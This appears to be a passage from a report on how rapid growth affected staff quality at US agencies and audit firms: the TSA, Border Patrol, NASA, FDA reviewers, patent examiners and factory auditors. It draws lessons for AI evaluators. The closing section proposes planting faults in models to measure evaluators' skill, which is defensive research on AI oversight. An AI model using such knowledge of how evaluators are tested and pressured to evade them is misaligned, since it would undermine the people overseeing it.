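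Most recruits were newcomers, although some had worked for the private companies. They had to be American citizens and normally had to have finished secondary school. The law required 40 hours of classroom teaching and 60 hours of training on the job, so a new screener could qualify in a few weeks.

The TSA paid a contractor, NCS Pearson, to test and select applicants, but had too few staff of its own to supervise the work. A 2005 review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the TSA first estimated the cost at $104 million but ended up paying $741 million. Part of the increase came from moving the assessments from the company's existing offices to hotels and other temporary sites around the country. Defence Department auditors questioned about $303 million of the spending.

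The TSA also let some screeners start work before it had finished their background checks, the inspector general reported in 2004. By mid-2003 it had dismissed about 1,200 screeners, 2 per cent of the total, after later checks, and 85 of them had convictions for serious crimes. All of those dismissed had worked at security checkpoints in the meantime. The TSA could have avoided this by missing its deadline or by checking fewer applicants earlier and more thoroughly.

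The training tests were weak as well. In 2003 the inspector general found that 22 of the 25 questions on a final exam for baggage screeners had already appeared in practice quizzes, so a trainee could pass by remembering the answers. The same year the GAO reported that the TSA had not finished its programmes for refresher and supervisor training.

Undercover tests at checkpoints provide only limited evidence of the results. The TSA kept most of the scores secret, but Clark Kent Ervin, the inspector general, told Congress in 2004 that federal screeners had performed about the same as private ones at five airports that had kept contractors, "which is to say, equally poorly". The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hiring rush, because the private companies had to follow the TSA's rules on pay, selection and training.

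Test results from before and after 2002 also suggest that newcomers were not to blame for everything. Private screeners missed 20 per cent of the dangerous objects in government tests in 1987. The GAO found that their average annual turnover at 19 large airports reached 126 per cent in 1998–99, so the screeners the TSA replaced were often newcomers too. In 2015, when the agency was 13 years old, undercover testers got weapons or fake explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. Screening is dull and real threats almost never appear, and experience may do little to offset that.

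### The Border Patrol surge

In May 2006 President George W. Bush announced that the Border Patrol would hire 6,000 more agents by the end of 2008. The agency publishes its number of agents for each budget year, which ends in September:

| Year | Agents | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 11,264 | |
| 2006 | 12,349 | 1.10 times |
| 2007 | 14,923 | 1.21 times |
| 2008 | 17,499 | 1.17 times |
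| 2009 | 20,119 | 1.15 times |

The number of agents grew by 79 per cent between 2005 and 2009, so at least 44 per cent of the agents in 2009 had joined since 2005.

New Border Patrol agents attended an academy and then trained in the field under experienced colleagues. In 2007 the agency cut the basic course from 81 days to 55, with extra weeks for recruits who did not speak Spanish. Teaching Spanish only to people who needed it was a sensible way to save time. But the academy could expand more easily than the supply of field supervisors. In March 2007, with much of the expansion still to come, the GAO reported that sectors on the Mexican border had between 7 and 11 agents for each supervisor, while officials wanted a ratio of no more than 5 to 1 for new agents.

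Vetting fell behind too. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had a policy of giving every applicant for a law enforcement job a polygraph (lie detector) test. Fewer than 15 per cent of applicants took one in 2009, according to the Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010. The agency was also supposed to recheck existing staff every five years, but in March 2010 it had a backlog of about 10,000 cases, which it expected to reach 19,000 within months.

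The hiring surge is a likely cause of the backlog, because the people vetting thousands of applicants had less time to check existing staff. Its effect on corruption is much less clear. In 2012 the GAO counted 144 current or former employees of the parent agency who had been arrested or charged over corruption since October 2004. They were well under 1 per cent of the workforce.

That count includes customs officers at border crossings, who were not part of the Border Patrol's expansion, and people who had joined long before it. A larger workforce would also have more employees arrested even if new agents were as honest as the old ones. To show that the surge was to blame, an investigator would have to compare agents hired during it with agents hired earlier, at the same length of service and in similar posts. The GAO also found that the agency did not track which checks had exposed unsuitable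 applicants, so it could not tell which ones were worth the delay.

An outside panel reported in 2015 that the parent agency had far more corruption arrests per employee than other federal law enforcement agencies. The per-employee rate is a better measure than the raw count, but smugglers offer bribes to border guards more often than to most federal agents. The panel thought the agency needed many more internal investigators, whom it had hired more slowly than agents.

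Stricter vetting made it harder to recruit enough agents. From 2013 every Border Patrol applicant had to take a polygraph, and by 2017 about two-thirds were failing, according to the Associated Press. The agency shrank because it could not replace everyone who left. Polygraphs often give wrong results, so the agency must have rejected some honest applicants along with the dishonest ones.

### Which agencies resemble AI evaluators?

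The four cases differ greatly in how many newcomers each experienced employee had to help. The next table applies the formula used for AI organisations to each agency's fast growth. The NASA figure is based on actual attrition, and the others on an assumed rate of 15 per cent a year.

| Organisation and period | Growth in a year | First-year staff per longer-serving colleague |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review, average from 1992 to 2001 | 1.07 times | 0.26 |
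| Border Patrol, 2007 | 1.21 times | 0.42 |
| NASA permanent staff, year to June 1962 | 1.33 times | 0.53 |
| NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, year to June 1962 | 2.25 times | 1.65 |
| TSA, 2002 | From 13 employees to tens of thousands | Almost everyone was new |

An AI evaluation organisation that doubles in a year is growing much faster than the Border Patrol did at its peak. It is also far smaller, which makes it easier to manage in some ways. The head of a 50-person organisation can know everyone's work, while the head of the TSA had to rely on forms and contractors. Most of the TSA's troubles came from repeating one simple task tens of thousands of times. METR or UK AISI would never need a recruitment contract as large as the TSA's, which was worth $741 million.

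The security problems are more relevant. If an evaluator has six people inside a developer, one bad hire gives an untrustworthy person access to a large share of the developer's secrets. A small organisation can finish checking six people before they start, so it has less excuse than the TSA for skipping the checks. To avoid the problem of repeated exam questions, anyone who trains evaluators should require newcomers to find a fault in a model that the course did not cover.

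A government could follow NASA's example by moving a working team, with its managers and equipment, from a defence laboratory into its AI institute. The institute could then grow without giving supervisors more newcomers than they can teach. METR would find this harder because it would have to persuade a university or company to part with a team. Any transferred team would also need relevant experience, as von Braun's engineers had from building rockets.

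Borrowing managers suits a large programme better than a small evaluator. Phillips had to coordinate several centres and hundreds of thousands of contractors' employees, a task closer to the Manhattan Project than to testing a model. The AI equivalent would be someone who coordinates several evaluators' work at one developer so that they do not all test the same thing. An evaluator with 50 staff may need only a good operations manager, and the evaluator would still have to ensure that people acted on what the manager found.

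The FDA is the closest match to AI evaluation because its specialist reviewers examine a company's product before the public can use it, and they depend partly on evidence from the company. As in bank supervision, compulsory fees gave the agency a steady income that no company could withdraw after a harsh review. AI evaluators have no such arrangement. A government could introduce similar fees without the FDA's strict deadlines, or let evaluators extend a review when they find something worrying.

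The FDA's reviewers also had more power to resist being rushed. They could miss the deadline in one in ten cases without breaking the agreement, and a drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. An AI developer that gives outside testers a few days before a launch can release the model whether or not they have finished.

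## Do less experienced evaluators judge worse?

Patent offices and factory auditing firms handle thousands of similar cases and record who judged each one, so researchers can compare newcomers with experienced colleagues. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for AI evaluators, because AI organisations do not publish how long their evaluators have worked there. The findings for patent examiners and factory auditors seem to conflict. Experienced patent examiners searched less and approved more applications than newcomers, while experienced factory auditors reported more problems.

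### Experienced patent examiners approve more applications

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. At the US Patent and Trademark Office, an examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and should refuse a patent if the invention is not new or would have been obvious to a specialist. Most applicants receive a rejection at first and respond by disputing it or narrowing their claims. The process can take three or four years, but the examiner spends only about 18 hours on the application.

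Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,846 applications from January 2001 until the office granted a patent or the applicant gave up. They compared examiners within the same technical unit. Their estimates work out as follows:

| Examiner's experience | Applications granted | Patents granted without any rejection | Earlier patents the examiner cited |
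|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 66% | 11% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 years | 72% | 17% | 6.2 |
| 5–7 years | 77% | 22% | 5.6 |
| 8 years or more | 78% | 24% | 4.8 |

The last column is a rough measure of how hard examiners searched. It covers only applications that became patents and leaves out the prior art that applicants supplied.

Lemley and Sampat found little sign that supervisors gave experienced examiners better applications. They questioned about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors, and learned that most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. Experienced examiners also did not consistently receive longer applications or ones filed in more countries.

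About a fifth of the examiners had left by the end of 2006. They had granted patents at almost the same rate as equally experienced colleagues who stayed, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that strict examiners leave early and lenient ones stay.

That leaves several explanations that the study could not separate. Examiners must handle applications faster as they rise through the pay grades. Senior examiners can also approve patents without a colleague's review, and their technical knowledge may be out of date.

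### Strictness and skill

Experienced examiners can have a higher grant rate than newcomers and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose that 75 of every 100 applications deserve a patent. A newcomer grants 66, including 62 of the deserving ones, and makes 17 mistakes (13 wrong refusals and 4 wrong grants). An experienced colleague grants 77, including 71 of the deserving ones, and makes 10 mistakes (4 wrong refusals and 6 wrong grants).

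Now suppose that only 60 of the 100 applications deserve a patent. The newcomer again grants 66, but wrongly grants 11 and wrongly refuses 5, for a total of 16 mistakes. The colleague again grants 77, but wrongly grants 20 and wrongly refuses 3, for a total of 23. The newcomer is now the better judge, even though the grant rates haven't changed. To tell which case is closer to the truth, a researcher needs independent evidence of which applications deserved a patent.

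Inventors had applied for both American and European patents on 2,731 of the inventions studied. When the European Patent Office granted a patent, the American examiner's experience made no significant difference to the American decision. When it rejected the application, American examiners in their first two years granted a patent in about 54 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for those with five to seven years' experience and 65 per cent for those with eight or more.

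If the European decisions were right, experienced examiners approved more bad applications and were no better at recognising good ones. However, Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to treat those decisions as correct, because critics also accused the European office of granting weak patents. The two offices also apply different laws.

Experienced examiners also granted more patents at the first attempt, without any rejection to prompt the applicant to narrow the claims. Those grants are hard to explain by saying that experienced examiners are quicker to find the part of an invention that deserves a patent and persuade the applicant to narrow the claims. Lemley and Sampat took the first-attempt grants, together with the shorter lists of prior art, as a sign that senior examiners were doing less work. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because someone who knows a field well may find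 the one earlier patent that matters without listing five others, and may recognise a sound application straight away.

Newcomers' strictness can also affect a whole field. More than 60 per cent of the examiners in computing had less than a year's experience, compared with under 20 per cent in mechanics and chemistry, and computing had the lowest grant rate of any industry. Lemley and Sampat suggested that a patenting boom may therefore limit itself, because more applications lead the office to hire more new examiners, who reject a larger share of applications.

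### The effect of having less time

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman had the pay-grade data that the earlier study lacked. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at GS-7, a junior grade, and 23.4 hours at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

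*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used data on about 1.4 million applications and 9,000 examiners. It compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so permanent differences between examiners could not explain the result. An examiner's grant rate rose by 19 percentage points between grades GS-7 and GS-14, or by 11 points after also controlling for years of service. These estimates come from a working paper and may differ from those in the 2017 published version.

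Years of service had a separate effect. At the same pay grade, examiners with two to five years' service had a grant rate about 8 points higher than in their first two years. The difference then shrank and had disappeared by 14 years of service.

The two effects are clearest in the same examiners' records at GS-14. Their grant rates jumped when they reached the grade, then fell as they stayed there. From the ninth year onwards, the rate was about 7 points below its level just after promotion. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better cases for rejection, but that each promotion interrupts this by leaving them less time to do so.

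The reasons examiners gave for rejections support this explanation. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents and explain why a specialist would have done the same, which takes longer than other kinds of rejection. As examiners were promoted from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of their rejections based on obviousness fell by 4 percentage points. They also contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed in each patent.

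Frakes and Wasserman also tried to judge the extra patents by what happened to them later. Owners were less likely to pay to renew patents that examiners had granted at higher grades, which suggests that these patents were worth less. The evidence from citations by later patents was weaker. Neither measure shows directly that an examiner made a mistake, because a valid patent can be worthless.

Promotion changes supervision as well as time, which makes the result harder to interpret. Examiners gain some power to approve their own work within GS-13 and full power at GS-14. But their grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks at those points, but grant rates then fell in the following years, so supervisors would have had to become stricter again, which seems unlikely.

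Another difficulty is that many junior examiners are promoted within a year. At the lower grades, the estimates that separate the effect of time from that of experience therefore depend on examiners who were promoted more slowly. Those promoted quickly may have behaved differently.

Lack of time pushes patent examiners towards approval because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who cannot give a good reason to refuse the application must grant it. If inventors had to prove their case instead, hurried examiners might refuse too many applications.

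### Habits from the first year

Years of service can also be misleading because people who joined in different years learned the job under different managers. In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) tested whether those early lessons lasted.

In the 1990s the patent office described its "primary mission" as helping customers get patents. By 1996 it had halved the staff who checked examiners' decisions, and the remaining staff reviewed only 2 per cent of approved applications, half of what the office had said it needed for valid results. In 2003 and 2004 it increased second reviews, introduced regular tests of examiners' competence and more than doubled the number of reviewers. The president of the examiners' union said that examiners became afraid to approve applications. The director who took over in 2009 told staff that quality did not mean rejection and removed some of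 the checks.

Examiners the office hired in 1993 granted 84 per cent of the applications they decided between 2002 and 2012, while those it hired in 2010 granted 45 per cent. Most of this gap has other causes. For example, the 2010 recruits were more junior and had not yet joined in the early 2000s, when the whole office granted more.

Frakes and Wasserman controlled for the year of each decision, the technical field, and the examiner's experience, pay grade and total length of service. After these controls, approval rates were still about 11 percentage points lower for examiners recruited in the late 2000s than for those recruited in 1993. The 2003 recruits were already about 5 points stricter than the 2002 recruits. Examiners hired earlier also became stricter in the 2000s, but they still approved more than the newcomers did.

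The office might have hired different kinds of people in different years. When jobs are scarce, for instance, it may attract more capable recruits who are better at finding reasons to reject. Grant rates did not follow unemployment as this explanation predicts, but the study could not rule out every change in who applied.

Frakes and Wasserman used an expansion in 2006 as a further test. The office was hiring about 2,000 examiners over two years, which increased the number of examiners by 50 per cent. With 15 per cent attrition, that would mean about 0.44 first-year staff for each longer-serving colleague, similar to the Border Patrol during its surge. Previously, new examiners had spent two or three weeks in class and then learned from supervisors while handling real applications. The office decided that its senior examiners could not train so many people, so it opened an academy with an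 eight-month course. Recruits trained in groups of about 16, and each group had a main trainer and an assistant.

In 2006 roughly half of the 1,218 recruits took the long course and the rest took the short one. The office assigned them to courses by technical field, so the comparison had to allow for each field's usual grant rate. Those who took the long course later had a grant rate about 2.3 percentage points lower than the others.

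Frakes and Wasserman conclude that longer training passed on more of the office's strict attitude to recruits. It might also have made recruits better at finding good reasons to refuse a patent, and the study's results are consistent with both explanations.

The year examiners were hired does little to explain the original gap between newcomers and those with five to seven years' experience. After Frakes and Wasserman's adjustments, examiners granted patents at roughly similar rates whichever year they were hired between 1993 and 2001. The promotions that left experienced examiners with less time are a likelier cause.

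### What makes factory auditors report more problems

Clothing brands, toy companies and other buyers hire auditors to check whether suppliers' factories follow rules on safety, pay, working hours and child labour. The auditors can miss obvious dangers. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

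Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors checked for violations using a common list and found 6.5 on average. Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory. They also allowed for the year and the number of earlier visits, because factories tend to fix problems between visits.

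| Difference in the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Longest-serving auditor has five years at the firm instead of one | About 20% more |
| Most highly trained auditor has taken nine of the firm's courses instead of two | About one more per audit |
| At least one auditor has a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| At least one auditor has inspected this factory before | 4% fewer |
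| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

The 20 per cent figure follows from the study's formula. If t is the longest-serving auditor's years at the firm, the expected number of violations is proportional to:

e^(0.07t − 0.004t²)

The squared term means that each extra year adds less than the one before. With these rounded numbers, reported violations peak at about nine years' service and then decline. Short and colleagues had expected the gains to slow. Auditors learn how factories hide violations, such as child labour when no children are present on the day of the audit, but they may also grow confident enough to ignore minor breaches.

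The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and made sure each team had a qualified leader. The results are therefore less likely to reflect experienced auditors being sent to worse factories, and comparing audits of the same factory reduces that risk further. Specific training courses were also linked to finding more violations, while a graduate degree was not. The link with training is harder to interpret, because keen auditors may both take more courses and search more thoroughly.

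Reporting more violations or rejecting more patent applications does not always mean doing the job better. But it is easier to verify that an exit is blocked than that an invention is obvious, and the yes-or-no list left auditors less room for judgement. The audit results are therefore somewhat stronger evidence that experience improves detection than the patent figures are that it makes people careless. The findings from the two occupations are also less contradictory than they first appear, because when patent examiners stayed in one grade for years, with the same time for each application, they too eventually rejected more.

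### Familiarity with the party under examination

Factory auditors with more years in the job reported more violations, but those who had visited the same factory before reported fewer. A returning auditor may concentrate on the problems she found last time and overlook new ones. She may also have become friendly with the managers, or they may feel bold enough to pressure her or offer her a bribe. Short and colleagues could not tell which of these happened.

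They recommend changing the auditors who visit each factory. One drawback is that returning auditors could work faster, according to managers at several auditing firms. The 4 per cent drop also applied to any team with at least one returning member, so the study does not show that adding a newcomer is enough to prevent it.

Financial pressure had about twice the effect of familiarity. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay for the audit, and Short and colleagues learned in interviews that the factory's record did not drive this choice. So factories that expected a good result do not seem to have volunteered to pay, which makes it more plausible that payment itself influenced what auditors reported.

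### How these findings apply to AI evaluators

Familiarity causes the same problem for embedded AI evaluators. METR's team at Anthropic will understand the company's systems better after six months, but may also come to share its staff's assumptions. Bank regulators rotate their lead examiners for this reason. Factory visits are a poor guide to how soon AI evaluators should rotate, because learning a developer's internal tools takes much longer than learning the layout of a factory. An easier precaution would be to have an evaluator from outside the team review its main findings, if the developer let her see the evidence.

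The finding on payment is relevant to Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, because a developer that pays its own evaluator is in the same position as a supplier that pays its auditor. This is a reason to be cautious about such arrangements, but it doesn't prove that any particular evaluator is biased.

The patent results are most relevant to outside testers who now get days with a model instead of weeks. AI testers also work under a rule that favours approval, since a developer can release a model unless someone finds a reason not to. More experienced testers may make better use of a short testing period, but the patent examiners were already experienced when their grant rates rose. FDA reviewers also seem to have hurried before deadlines, despite their legal powers. Giving each tester more time, or fewer things to test, may help more than replacing new testers with experienced ones.

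The cohort study should concern organisations that double in size every year, because more than half of their staff are in their first year and what those people learn now could shape decisions for a long time. If managers treat an inconclusive test as a pass because a launch is near, new evaluators may keep doing so after the pressure has eased. Formal training could prevent this habit or spread it faster, depending on what it teaches.

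None of these studies measures how much experience improves an AI evaluation. The testing incidents of 2026 can't settle the question on their own either, because a novice, a hurried expert or a bad procedure could cause a mistake such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet.

AI organisations could measure the effect of experience by asking new and experienced evaluators to score the same records of model behaviour independently. This would show how often the two groups disagree and whether newcomers raise concerns more often. But agreement wouldn't show that the scores are accurate, because people who trained together may make the same mistake, as a year's intake of patent examiners might.

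A better test would mix models in which the organisation had planted faults with models that lack those faults. The organisation would then know the right answers, which the patent researchers did not. It could count each evaluator's missed faults and false alarms, and so separate skill from strictness. If it also varied the time allowed, it could find out whether an experienced evaluator with two days does better than a newcomer with two weeks. The main difficulty is that the planted faults must be realistic and hard to find, and the people best able to create them are the experienced evaluators already in short supply.
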